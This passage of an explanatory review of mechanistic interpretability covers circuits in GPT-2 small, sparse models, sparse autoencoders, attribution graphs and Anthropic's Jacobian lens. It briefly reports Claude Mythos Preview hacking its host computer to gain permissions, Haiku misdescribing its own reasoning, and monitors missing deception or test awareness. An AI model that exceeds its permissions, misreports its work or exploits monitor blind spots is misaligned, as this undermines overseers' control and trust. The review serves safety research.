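Extending an explanation to a new task has caused similar trouble. McCracken and colleagues recount how researchers generalised the Clock to networks that combine permutations, but another team then trained networks under identical conditions and found a different algorithm. For modular multiplication, earlier analyses used waves suited to addition, which made the network seem to lack a simple algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) used a more suitable set of waves and found that the network turns multiplication into addition by using exponents. Modulo 5, for example, 3 is 2³ and 4 is 2², so their product is 2⁵, which equals 2, the remainder when 12 is divided by 5. A failure to find a simple mechanism is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

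A guarantee therefore requires someone to check the explanation again for each new network, and probably after retraining as well. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) offers a possible shortcut, an algorithm that estimates whether two networks share an interpretation without first interpreting either of them.

### A circuit in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads, which are units that select earlier tokens and copy information from them. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how these heads complete a sentence that begins "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". It should end with "Mary", the indirect object, which is the name that has appeared only once.

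The researchers worked backwards from the output. They replaced each head's direct contribution with its contribution on a similar sentence containing three unrelated names, and measured how far the preference for "Mary" fell. They then looked for the heads that influenced the important ones, and so on back to the start. The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven groups:

| Heads | Role in the example |
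| --- | --- |
| Duplicate token heads | At the second "John", find the first one and record its position |
| Previous token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the next word, "went" |
| Induction heads | Use that copy to detect the repetition by a second route |
| S-inhibition heads | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | Find the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output |
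| Negative name mover heads | Lower the score of the name they find, perhaps to avoid overconfidence |
| Backup name mover heads | Copy the name if the ordinary name movers are missing |

Researchers had already found induction heads in other transformers. If a text contains A followed by B, an induction head raises the probability of B when A appears again. After "Marie Curie", for instance, it would promote "Curie" the next time "Marie" appeared. It relies on an earlier head that marks each token with the one before it. In this circuit, however, the induction heads mainly pass on the position of the repeated name. Knowing a component's usual function is therefore not enough to predict what it does in a new setting.

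Wang and colleagues measured success by the gap between the scores for the two names. Over 100,000 prompts the full model's average gap was 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". They then replaced every head outside the circuit with its average activation on similar sentences. The gap was within 0.46 of the original, so they report that the circuit recovers 87% of the model's performance.

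The missing 13% understates the remaining problems. When the researchers disabled all the name movers, the gap fell by only 5% because the backup heads took over. They also removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model, which should have similar effects if the circuit is complete. The circuit passed this test when they chose the heads at random or removed one group at a time. But when they searched for sets of heads that would make it fail, they found some whose removal left the circuit and the model up to 3.09 apart, nearly the whole original gap. The account also leaves out the MLPs, the blocks of ordinary neurons, even though the model could not do the task when all the MLPs after the first layer were disabled.

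The circuit helped to predict a failure. Since the model detects a repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. Adding the sentence "Mary had a good day" in the middle made the model prefer "John" on 23% of prompts, compared with 0.7% normally. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found these prompts without the circuit, and that they do not fully understand how the model processes them.

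Even the model's success rate depends on how the task is specified. Wang and colleagues found that the model gave "Mary" a higher probability than "John" on 99.3% of prompts, but the average probability of "Mary" was only 49%, because other words could also follow. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy on the same task. Different prompts or a stricter definition of success probably explain most of the difference.

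### Making the network easier to read

Another approach is to train a network to have simpler circuits. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained models at OpenAI on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections to trace. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers then removed as much of each model as they could while it still performed the task. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models with similar overall performance.

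One task is to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes, such as neurons and attention channels, and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where it determines the output. The network could still do the task when all its other parts were fixed at their average values, but not when only these parts were removed.

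The explanation of a bracket-counting circuit revealed a class of failures that tests on short lists would have missed. The model has to close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list is inside another list. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, and a later head checks whether the average is above a threshold. The average shrinks as the text gets longer, so Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would lose track of the nesting in a long list, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

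Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable capability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the best models. The team interpreted three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day's work. Larger sparse models are more capable for a given level of interpretability, but keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult. The team has also trained sparse models to mirror dense ones layer by layer. In early tests, changing a quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and transferring the change to the dense model made the dense model switch marks too. The team suggests using this method on narrow but important behaviour such as deception.

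*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined single weights and found that people can describe the role of a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models, far more than in dense models.

Weight decomposition tries to split up a network that already exists. It writes the weights *W* as a sum of simple pieces:

*W* = *W*₁ + *W*₂ + … + *W*ₘ

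The aim is for only a few pieces to matter for any one input, so that removing the rest would barely change the output. Each piece typically responds to one direction in the activations and writes to one other. According to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), activation-based methods can show what was active on an input, but they do not provide a standard way to divide the network into reusable parts. Training builds the mechanisms into the weights, so it is natural to look for them there.

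*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), from the company Goodfire and its collaborators, applied this approach to a language model with a harsher test. During the decomposition, an adversary chooses which supposedly unimportant pieces to remove, searching for the combination that does the most damage. Pieces found this way should be more trustworthy than pieces tested only with random removals, but the search can miss damaging combinations, so it is not a proof.

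### Networks with fewer than 1,500 weights

*AlgZoo*, published by the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC) in January 2026, applies a stricter standard to much smaller networks. It is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, intended as test cases for understanding networks completely. The networks perform simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. To meet ARC's standard, an explanation must allow researchers to estimate a network's accuracy by deduction from its weights instead of by measurement on samples.

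ARC managed this for a network with 10 weights that has to pick the smaller of two numbers, *x*₀ and *x*₁. The network picks *x*₁ if

*a*₀*x*₀ − *a*₁*x*₁ > 0

and *x*₀ otherwise. The positive coefficients *a*₀ and *a*₁ depend on the region in which the inputs fall. If they were always equal, the network would never be wrong. In most regions the difference between them only reinforces the right choice. In the remaining two they differ by about 1 part in 2,048, which leaves a thin wedge of inputs where the network makes mistakes. The wedge covers 1/(2π × 2,048) of the plane around the origin, or about 1 in 13,000 random inputs. This is very close to the error rate that ARC measured, and sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to establish it.

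ARC considers a network with 32 weights more or less understood. It has not managed to understand one with 432 weights, which picks the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. The researchers worked out what several of its 16 neurons do, including one that keeps track of the largest number seen before the latest one. They used the idea to build a larger network by hand that is 99% accurate. But most of the original network's other neurons have too many connections to untangle, and small errors in the approximate descriptions add up. Running the 432-weight network on 10,000 random lists would measure its accuracy to within about 0.4 percentage points. ARC would regard it as "a major research breakthrough" to deduce the accuracy from the weights as precisely as sampling does with the same amount of computation.

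Volunteers soon described more of this network, partly by fitting formulas to its activations, but their work does not yet provide the estimate ARC asked for. By September 2026, ARC had not announced that any person or AI agent had solved the problem. It had also opened a contest to improve its estimates for networks with random weights.

Unexplained networks are also a fairer test of AI agents than famous ones. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) shows GPT-5 listing the main groups of heads in the indirect object circuit, their functions and some of their locations, so an agent that reports this circuit may be recalling the published result.

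### The missing error rate

A match of 95% or 87% between an explanation and a network is not an error rate. Suppose the correct name leads the wrong one by 4 on nine prompts and trails it by 1 on the tenth. The average lead is 3.5, about the same as GPT-2 small's, but the model scores the wrong name higher on one prompt in ten. An explanation could reproduce that average very well without revealing the failure.

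Gaps in an explanation hardly matter for a network that adds modulo 113, because a computer can test the network on all 12,769 sums. Nobody can test GPT-2 small on every sentence that contains two names, so an explanation of how it completes them would support a guarantee only if it included a proved or measured limit on how often the parts it leaves out change the answer.

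## Reading the internals of a large language model

The largest commercial models are probably more than a thousand times the size of GPT-2 small, and nobody has produced a complete account of one. Researchers who study their internals look for partial explanations instead. Some translate the activations at one layer into features that people can name. Others trace the computation on a single prompt, or work out which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce later.

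### Sparse autoencoders

Superposition makes activations hard to read because each neuron helps represent many features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to separate the features. It rewrites the activations as a short list of active features and reconstructs the original activations from that list.

Let *x* be the list of numbers in the residual stream for one token at one layer. The encoder computes how active each feature is:

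*f_i*(*x*) = ReLU(*e_i* · *x* + *b_i*)

The product *e_i* · *x* multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds up the results, so it is large when *x* points in the direction *e_i*. The number *b_i* acts as a threshold, and the ReLU sets everything below it to zero. The decoder then gives each feature a direction *d_i* of its own and adds up the directions in proportion to the activity:

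*x̂* = *c* + Σ *f_i*(*x*) *d_i*

Training adjusts all these numbers, over a very large collection of recorded activations, to make the following loss small:

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *f_i*(*x*) ‖*d_i*‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes active features, and λ sets its weight. The penalty includes the length of *d_i* because training could otherwise make the penalty tiny by shrinking every *f_i* and lengthening every *d_i* to match.

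After training, researchers have to infer what each feature means, because nobody chose the meanings in advance. They collect the passages on which a feature is most active, and a person or another language model writes a label that fits those passages. Researchers can check the label by asking a model to use it to predict how active the feature will be on new passages.

An October 2023 paper in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* extracted many readable features from a single-layer transformer. Seven months later, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model. The researchers trained three autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through the network, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on a typical token. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge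 in several languages and in photographs, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. When the researchers held this feature at ten times its highest normal value, the model described itself as the bridge.

### What the dictionaries miss

The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations (how much they differ from token to token), leaving up to 35% unexplained. Sonnet could name every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them, even in the largest dictionary. About 65% of that dictionary's features were "dead", meaning they were never active on a sample of 10 million tokens. The team thought that finding all the features with this method would take far more computation than training the model had.

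A larger dictionary can divide an old feature into several narrower ones, as well as add new features. Researchers call this division feature splitting. The smallest autoencoder had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven narrower ones. The number of features therefore depends partly on the size of the dictionary researchers chose to train.

Absorption is a more serious fault for anyone who wants to monitor a feature, and it follows directly from the loss. Suppose a model marks deceptive text with one direction and phishing emails with another, at right angles and each of length 1. Every phishing email is deceptive, so its activation is the sum of the two. A dictionary with one feature per direction has a sparsity penalty of 1 + 1 = 2 on such an email, leaving out the factor λ. A different dictionary could replace the phishing feature with one that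 points along the sum. It would reconstruct the email equally well with one active feature of strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41. Training favours the dictionary with the lower penalty. In that dictionary, the feature labelled "deception" responds to other kinds of deception but stays at zero on phishing emails, so someone monitoring it would miss them.

Barez and colleagues also list duplicate features and features that change when researchers repeat the training from a different random start. Many dictionaries can achieve nearly the same loss, and the random start helps determine which one training produces. A finding that no deception feature was active on a prompt therefore depends partly on the dictionary used, since another dictionary for the same model might contain one that was active.

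The labels can also mislead. The blog Astral Codex Ten notes that a feature labelled "God" might also respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no obvious connection. Researchers who write a label from the strongest examples can easily miss this. The blog adds that for practical jobs such as lie detection, autoencoders have generally done no better than simpler methods.

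Even when a feature has a good label, researchers can't tell from the label what will happen if they remove the feature. Anthropic used an autoencoder to study why its model Claude Mythos Preview sometimes took overly aggressive actions, such as hacking the computer it was running on to gain extra permissions. The active features included some for security risks and unsafe code. According to Astral Codex Ten, suppressing these features made the model more aggressive, because they had been helping to hold it back.

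An autoencoder can be run on any prompt, but its measured accuracy is an average over text like its training data, and it may do much worse on unusual inputs. It describes the activations at one point in the network, but not how the earlier layers computed them or what the later layers do with them.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A transcoder imitates a computation instead of a set of activations. It takes the input of an MLP and learns to produce the MLP's output by way of sparse features. Lindsey and colleagues used a cross-layer version, in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to that layer and every later one. If *a_k* is the list of feature activations at layer *k*, the transcoder's estimate of the MLP output at layer ℓ is

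*ŷ*_ℓ = Σ_{*k* ≤ ℓ} *D*_{*k*→ℓ} *a_k*

where *D*_{*k*→ℓ} holds the directions in which features from layer *k* write at layer ℓ. The loss resembles that of an autoencoder, with the real MLP outputs as the target. A feature that matters at ten layers in a row can then appear once instead of ten times, which keeps the resulting diagrams shorter. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

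Putting the transcoder in place of all the MLPs gives a stand-in network made of parts that people can label. It makes errors, and they accumulate from layer to layer, so the researchers build a corrected version for each prompt:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its activations, including where each attention head looked.
2. They replace the MLPs with the transcoder, hold the attention patterns at their recorded values, and add a correction wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real one. On this prompt the stand-in now gives exactly the same output as the original.
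3. They draw a node for every active feature, input token, correction and likely output word. With attention held fixed, one feature affects the next by simple multiplication and addition. A feature with activation 3 and a connection of 0.5 to another feature adds 1.5 to that feature's input, so the arrow between them has a weight of 1.5.
4. They remove the nodes that have little influence on the output, and group similar features by hand.

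The result is an attribution graph. To decide what to remove in the last step, the researchers convert the arrows into shares, so that the sizes of the arrows into each node add up to 1. If "Texas" supplies 40% of the input to "Austin" and "Dallas" supplies 50% of the input to "Texas", then Dallas has an influence of 20% on Austin along that path. With *A* as the table of direct shares, the influence along paths of every length is

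*A* + *A*² + *A*³ + …

The sum ends because the arrows only ever lead forwards through the network.

The team used such a graph to study how Haiku writes rhymes. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Although the model produces one word at a time, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. The graph connected these features to the words leading up to the rhyme. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" feature in the original model, the line ended in "habit". When they added a feature for "green" instead, the model wrote a different line that ended in "green".

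Another graph showed that a model's account of its own reasoning can be wrong. To add 36 and 59, Haiku used one group of features to estimate the sum and another to work out its last digit, then combined the results to get 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

The corrections guarantee that the stand-in matches the original exactly, and would do so even if the transcoder were useless, so the match is not evidence that a graph is right. Judging a graph requires knowing how much of the influence on the output comes from the features and how much from the unlabelled corrections.

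Because attention is held fixed, a graph also leaves out why an attention head attended to a particular word. It can show only that information moved from that word to another. For some behaviour, the missing reason is nearly the whole explanation. To complete "Marie" with "Curie", an induction head mostly has to find the earlier place where "Marie" appeared.

Each graph describes a single prompt, and a rephrased prompt may need a new graph. Lindsey and colleagues reported a success rate of about a quarter, but they chose which prompts to study, so the rate doesn't estimate how often the method would work on a random sample of users' requests. The rhyme experiment is strong evidence that this model can plan ahead, but it doesn't measure how often the model does so.

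### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic published the Jacobian lens in July 2026. It is less detailed than an attribution graph, but it translates activations into words in the same way for every prompt. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) begin by asking which words the model would become more likely to say, now or later, if an activation in the middle of the network changed slightly.

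The Jacobian is the table of derivatives that answers this for one prompt. It shows how much each number in the final layer changes when each number at layer ℓ changes slightly. On any single prompt the answer depends heavily on context. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a British speaker discussing the Napoleonic Wars, for whom "enemy" makes "France" more likely. The researchers therefore average over a thousand prompts, over every position *t* in each prompt, and over every position *t*′ from *t* onwards:

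*J*_ℓ = average of ∂*h*_{final, *t*′} / ∂*h*_{ℓ, *t*}

Accidental links like the one between "enemy" and "France" mostly disappear in the average. What remains is a single table per layer, which converts an activation at that layer into its typical effect on the end of the network. The model already has a table, *W_U*, that turns the final layer into a score for each word in its vocabulary. Combining the two gives the readout:

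softmax(*W_U* norm(*J*_ℓ *h*_ℓ))

Here norm is the model's usual rescaling, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Each row of *W_U* *J*_ℓ is a direction at layer ℓ that corresponds to one word. An older method, the logit lens, applies *W_U* without *J*_ℓ. It works well near the output but usually gives meaningless results in earlier layers, where the network represents information differently.

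On the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the top entry in the readout for Claude Opus 4.5 was first 21, then 42 some layers later, and the answer, 49, only in the final layers. The model had not written either intermediate result.

The lens is a straight-line approximation to a curved function. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) works out when the approximation is good. If activations followed a bell curve, the function's average slope would equal the slope of the best-fitting line. They don't follow one exactly, and the two slopes can differ a lot. Take a feature *h* that is 0 on 90% of tokens and 1 on the rest, with an effect of *h*². The slope of *h*² is 2*h*, so the average slope is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. But switching the feature on changes the effect from 0 to 1, five times as much as the average slope suggests. In Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba,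 Yan and colleagues found that the errors from curvature and from the shape of the distribution both grew with distance from the output. This probably helps explain why readouts from roughly the first third of Anthropic's models are mostly unreadable.

### Swapping one concept for another

A readable word could still be a by-product that the model never uses. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged one concept for another inside the network. Let *v*₁ and *v*₂ be the directions for "spider" and "ant", and write the activation as

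*h* = *c*₁*v*₁ + *c*₂*v*₂ + *r*

where *r* is everything at right angles to both directions. The swap exchanges the two amounts and leaves the rest alone:

*h*′ = *c*₂*v*₁ + *c*₁*v*₂ + *r*

The researchers did this at several layers and let the model continue.

| Task | Swap | Normal output | Output after the swap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of legs on the animal that spins webs | spider → ant | 8 | 6 |
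| Opposite of "small", asked in Chinese | big → long | "big", in Chinese | "long", in Chinese |
| Rhyme for "The soldier marched into the night" | fight → light | "… the coming fight" | "… morning light" |
| Famous author in the language of a Spanish passage | Spanish → French | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the Spanish passage | Spanish → French | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |

On 50 questions with one unspoken intermediate step, the swap made the matching new answer the model's top answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. A wider test applied the same swap to different questions about the same thing, such as a country's capital, language and continent. It succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. In most failures, the original concept had been only weakly present in the lens.

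One objection is that the direction for "spider" might already contain some "8", so the researchers compared swapping the intermediate concept with swapping the answer itself. The intermediate swap took effect about 17% earlier in the network, which suggests that the model used the concept before it computed the answer.

This control did not work as well on another model. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) collects responses from outside experts whom Anthropic invited to comment. One of them, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, had earlier led the work on modular addition. He and two colleagues built a lens for Qwen 3.6 27B and reproduced the core findings, but on factual questions with an intermediate step, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the step. Nanda suspects that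 the questions were too easy and used pairs like France and Paris, whose directions may be closely related. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed altogether, possibly because of mistakes in the replication or because the model was weaker.

The effect of a swap also depends on the layer at which it is made. *MicroLens* (2026) examined a prompt in which the model has to give the opposite of "undue". Swapping "undue" for "rural" produced "urban", but only at layers 18 to 20. Before layer 18 the lens could not read the word, and from layer 21 later tokens had already received the information. For "comfortable" and "unfold", no layer worked. The lens did not rank "comfortable" among its top five words until layer 23, after the rest of the network had already used it.

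The basic lens also has directions only for single-token concepts, so it shows "prompt injection", an attack hidden in text that a model reads, as two separate words. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) derives directions for longer phrases. On five models, its swaps promoted the intended new answer in 28% to 61% of trials. Natural language autoencoders describe activations in full sentences, but they require more compute and their descriptions can include false details.

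### Is it a workspace?

Gurnee and colleagues argue that the lens reveals something like a global workspace. The term comes from a theory of human consciousness, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised systems at once. The researchers take no position on whether models have experiences. The theory matters for safety because, if every deliberate plan had to pass through the workspace, a monitor that read the workspace completely could catch all of them.

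The word directions seem to carry much of the model's unspoken reasoning, although they account for at most 10% of the variance in activations and about 25 of them are active at a time. In one experiment, the researchers found the direction for an intermediate concept without using the lens, then split it into a part that the word directions could express and a remainder. The first part had 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28%, and in 6% when the researchers stopped the concept from re-entering the word directions later in the network. Removing the ten strongest word directions at each token, across a wide band of layers, brought accuracy on multi-step questions close to zero but barely affected accuracy on multiple-choice tests.

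These results also make the 35% of variance that the Sonnet dictionary missed look more worrying. If less than a tenth of the variance can determine an answer, the missing 35% could easily contain a component that determines some other behaviour.

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the commentators, who helped to develop the workspace theory, welcomed the finding but pointed to several differences from the brain. The brain keeps information in its workspace through recurrent loops, which a transformer lacks within a single pass. Human working memory holds perhaps three or four items, not 25, although many of the 25 words overlap in meaning. They also wanted evidence of "ignition", the sudden all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace. Anthropic then fed the model blends of two country names. In early layers, the activations changed smoothly with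 the proportions of the blend, but from a little over a third of the way through the network, they jumped to one country or the other.

A second group of commentators, from the research organisations Eleos AI Research and Rethink Priorities, questioned the idea of broadcasting. In the classic theory, the workspace sends information to separate modules. Nobody has shown that language models have such modules, so it is unclear what broadcasting to all of them would mean. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, 2026) explains earlier results without the workspace analogy. In this theory, the lens favours directions along which a small disturbance persists and spreads consistently. Nanda accepts that models keep intermediate results in some shared space, but declines to judge the comparison with the brain and expects the lens to miss some concepts and produce many false positives.

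The last row of the table above is a bigger obstacle to a guarantee than any difference from the brain. The word "Spanish" was present in the lens while the model continued the passage, but replacing it with "French" had no effect, so the model must have used information from elsewhere. Gurnee and colleagues call such processing automatic and say they cannot predict which tasks will work this way. They warn that harmful behaviour might also bypass the lens if training had reinforced it often enough, and they do not claim that monitoring the lens is sufficient.

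The lens leaves most of the variance undescribed and doesn't explain how a concept got into the activations. Its tables are fixed for the whole model, but they are averages over a thousand prompts of ordinary text. Each readout describes one prompt, and the success rates apply only to the question sets tested.

A monitor's findings also depend on which words it looks for. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used the lens to look for a model's unspoken recognition that it was being tested. The researchers measured the chance that a case with this recognition would score higher than one without it, where guessing would give 0.5. With Anthropic's word list, the median over four benchmarks was 0.53. A longer list raised it to 0.72, though one benchmark stayed close to chance. The lens was the same with both lists, so a monitor that raises no alarm may be looking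 for the wrong words.

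## Testing whether an explanation is true

A feature label or circuit diagram is a hypothesis about what a network computes, and a convincing one can still be wrong. Researchers test it by changing something inside the network, measuring how much of the behaviour the proposed parts account for, and comparing the result with random parts or an untrained network. A wrong explanation can pass any of these tests, sometimes because of a technical choice, such as which number replaces a deleted activation. In 2026 several teams went beyond testing and proved that an explanation holds over a whole region of inputs or family of datasets.

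### Predicting the effect of a change

A correct explanation should let researchers predict what happens when they alter the network. Barez and colleagues recommend an interchange test, which copies a component's activations from one input into another and checks whether the output changes as expected. Replacing "spider" with "ant" was a similar test, since the explanation implied that the number of legs would change from 8 to 6.

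They also suggest comparing the predicted sizes of many effects with the measured ones, using both the correlation and the average error. Suppose a method gives three attention heads importance scores of 1, 2 and 3, and removing each head on its own lowers accuracy by 10, 20 and 30 points respectively. The correlation is perfect, but anyone who reads the scores as percentage points will underestimate the effects by a factor of ten.

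A correct prediction is much stronger evidence for an explanation if people could not have made it without that explanation. Barez and colleagues therefore propose asking people to predict the model's behaviour on new inputs, with and without the explanation, and reporting the difference in accuracy. By this standard, a label can describe a feature well and still be of little use. For example, nobody could have predicted from the feature labels that suppressing Claude Mythos Preview's features for security risks would make the model more aggressive.

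### Removing parts of the network

Barez and colleagues define two scores for a set of components *S*:

necessity = 1 − (performance without *S*) / (performance of the full model)

sufficiency = (performance with only *S*) / (performance of the full model)

Backup components can make the necessity score misleading. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* describes a toy model in which node A does half of a task and node B₁ does the other half. A third node, B₂, can also do B₁'s half, but B₁ normally keeps it inactive. Removing A halves the model's score. Removing B₁ leaves the score unchanged, because B₂ takes over. B₁ therefore has a necessity of 0, although it does half of the task on every normal run.

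The backup name mover heads in GPT-2 small work much like B₂. Wang and colleagues suspect, but have not confirmed, that these heads result from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns to function without them.

One remedy is to report both kinds of removal. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) measures how well a circuit performs when everything else is replaced, and uses a "kill" score to measure the damage from replacing the circuit itself. In the toy model, A and B₁ can do the whole task alone. When both are removed, the model still gets half the score through B₂, so the circuit is not the whole mechanism.

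A high necessity score can also be misleading, because a component whose removal ruins every task is necessary for each task without explaining any of them. Barez and colleagues therefore also measure specificity, which is the effect on the behaviour of interest divided by the total effect on that behaviour and a set of control behaviours. If removing a component does equal damage to the target behaviour and each of three control behaviours, its specificity is 0.25.

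### Choosing a replacement value

"Removing" a component means replacing its activation with another value, since the rest of the network still needs a number as input. Zero is the simplest choice, but it is arbitrary. If a component always outputs about 5, later components may depend on that value, so setting it to 0 can worsen the network's performance even if the component carries no information about the task. Wang and colleagues found that setting activations to zero gave noisy results.

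They used averages instead. One name appears twice in all their test sentences, so an average over those sentences would have preserved the repetition, which the circuit is supposed to detect. They therefore averaged over sentences with three different names, which keeps the information that a name is present but removes the information about which name it is and whether it is repeated.

Replacing a neuron's activation with its average can also give the rest of the network a value it has never received. For example, a neuron that is always either −1 or 1 can have an average of 0. Researchers can instead use the activation from a different real input. Gao and colleagues found it much easier to get good scores this way, but the resulting circuits were less satisfying, and they preferred averages because these led to more complete circuits. Their circuits still did not fully pass causal scrubbing,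 a stricter test that replaces activations with those from other inputs that should be interchangeable if the explanation is right.

The replacement value is one of six choices that *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) identifies. Researchers must also choose how finely to divide the network, whether to remove components or the connections between them, at which tokens to do so, whether to damage a normal run or repair a damaged one, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else. The paper compares several published studies, no two of which made all six choices the same way, so a score of 87% from one study cannot be ranked against a score of 95% from another. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, reports results for several replacement methods side by side, because changing the replacement method can reverse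 the ranking of the techniques being compared.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Researchers often express a circuit's faithfulness as a share of the model's performance. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses a common version:

faithfulness = [*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)] / [*m*(*M*) − *m*(∅)]

Here *m* is the average performance on the task, *M* is the full model, *C* is the model with everything outside the circuit replaced, and ∅ is the model with everything replaced. If *m*(*M*) = 4, *m*(*C*) = 3 and *m*(∅) = 0, the circuit's faithfulness is 3/4, or 75%.

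The faithfulness score can exceed 100%. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026), which looks for circuits behind refusal and sycophancy, calls a circuit faithful if it scores at least 85% and does not cap higher scores. But a circuit that scores above 100% also fails to match the model, and errors in opposite directions can cancel when scores are averaged. If the model's lead for the right answer is 3 on each of two prompts, and the circuit's lead is 6 on one and 0 on the other, the circuit's average faithfulness is 100%, although it doesn't match the model on either prompt.

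The refusal circuit also depends on how the researchers set up the comparison. They compared the model's normal run on a harmful prompt with a damaged run in which they removed a "refusal direction" from the activations throughout the model. The circuit they found rebuilds that direction at a chosen layer. They call it a reconstruction circuit and do not assume that refusal arises this way from an ordinary prompt.

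Wang and colleagues concluded from the backup heads that faithfulness alone was not enough to judge an explanation. The simpler circuit they used as a baseline leaves out the backup and negative name mover heads, so it is less complete than their main circuit, but it scored better on faithfulness. It came within 0.1 of the full model's average gap between the two names, while their main circuit was 0.46 away.

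Completeness is meant to prevent this. It requires the circuit *C* and the model *M* to remain similar after the same damage to both. If *F* is performance and *K* is any set of components in the circuit, then

|*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)|

should be small. Suppose a model contains two copies of a mechanism and an explanation mentions only the first. If *K* is the whole first copy, the circuit has nothing left, but the model still performs the task with the second copy, so the difference is large.

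The definition of completeness covers every possible subset *K*, and 26 attention heads have 67,108,864 subsets, so Wang and colleagues could test only some of them. Random subsets and whole groups of heads were enough to show that the simpler circuit was incomplete. Their own circuit failed only when they searched for the most damaging subsets, and on those it did about as badly as the simpler one. Completeness, like a safety promise, is a claim about every case, so passing some of the tests cannot establish it.

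A circuit is minimal if it contains nothing irrelevant to the task. Wang and colleagues checked this one node at a time, and for every node they found a situation in which removing it changed the score by at least 1% of the model's original gap. Niels and Iván show how such a test can go wrong, using an example in which node A does a task perfectly and two other nodes always output +1 and −1. Removing either of the two leaves a stray ±1 that ruins the answer, so both seem necessary, even though removing them together changes nothing. If researchers treat the pair as a single component, it correctly fails the test, so the result depends on how finely they divide the network.

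### Random circuits and untrained networks

Any search through a large network will find something, so researchers need to know how well a meaningless explanation would score. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of the same number of connections, and every circuit scored higher than all 100. This rules out pure chance quite well, but the test is easy to pass. The search had selected connections because they affected the output, whereas a random set often lacks any working path from the input to the output. Wang and colleagues' simpler circuit was a harder comparison because it was a plausible but incomplete explanation.

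Researchers can also check a test by applying it to circuits already known to be correct. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applied statistical tests to six circuits from the research literature. The circuits that researchers had built into a model by hand passed, so the tests can accept a correct circuit. Circuits discovered in trained models met the criteria to varying degrees.

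Ladner and Althoff cite a finding that sparse autoencoders trained on the activations of an untrained transformer with random weights produce features with readability scores similar to those from a trained one. The untrained network's activations still depend on the words in its input, so a feature that responds to "bridge" can probably appear without any learned concept of a bridge. A readable feature label is therefore weak evidence about what training has taught the model.

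### Several exact explanations of one network

An explanation can match a network perfectly and still not be the only one that does. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a toy network with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each 0 or 1. It has six parts:

- *v*₁ = *x*₂
- *v*₂ = *v*₃ = *x*₁
- *v*₄ = *v*₅ = *x*₁ ⊕ *x*₂
- *v*₆ = *x*₂ ⊕ *x*₂ = 0

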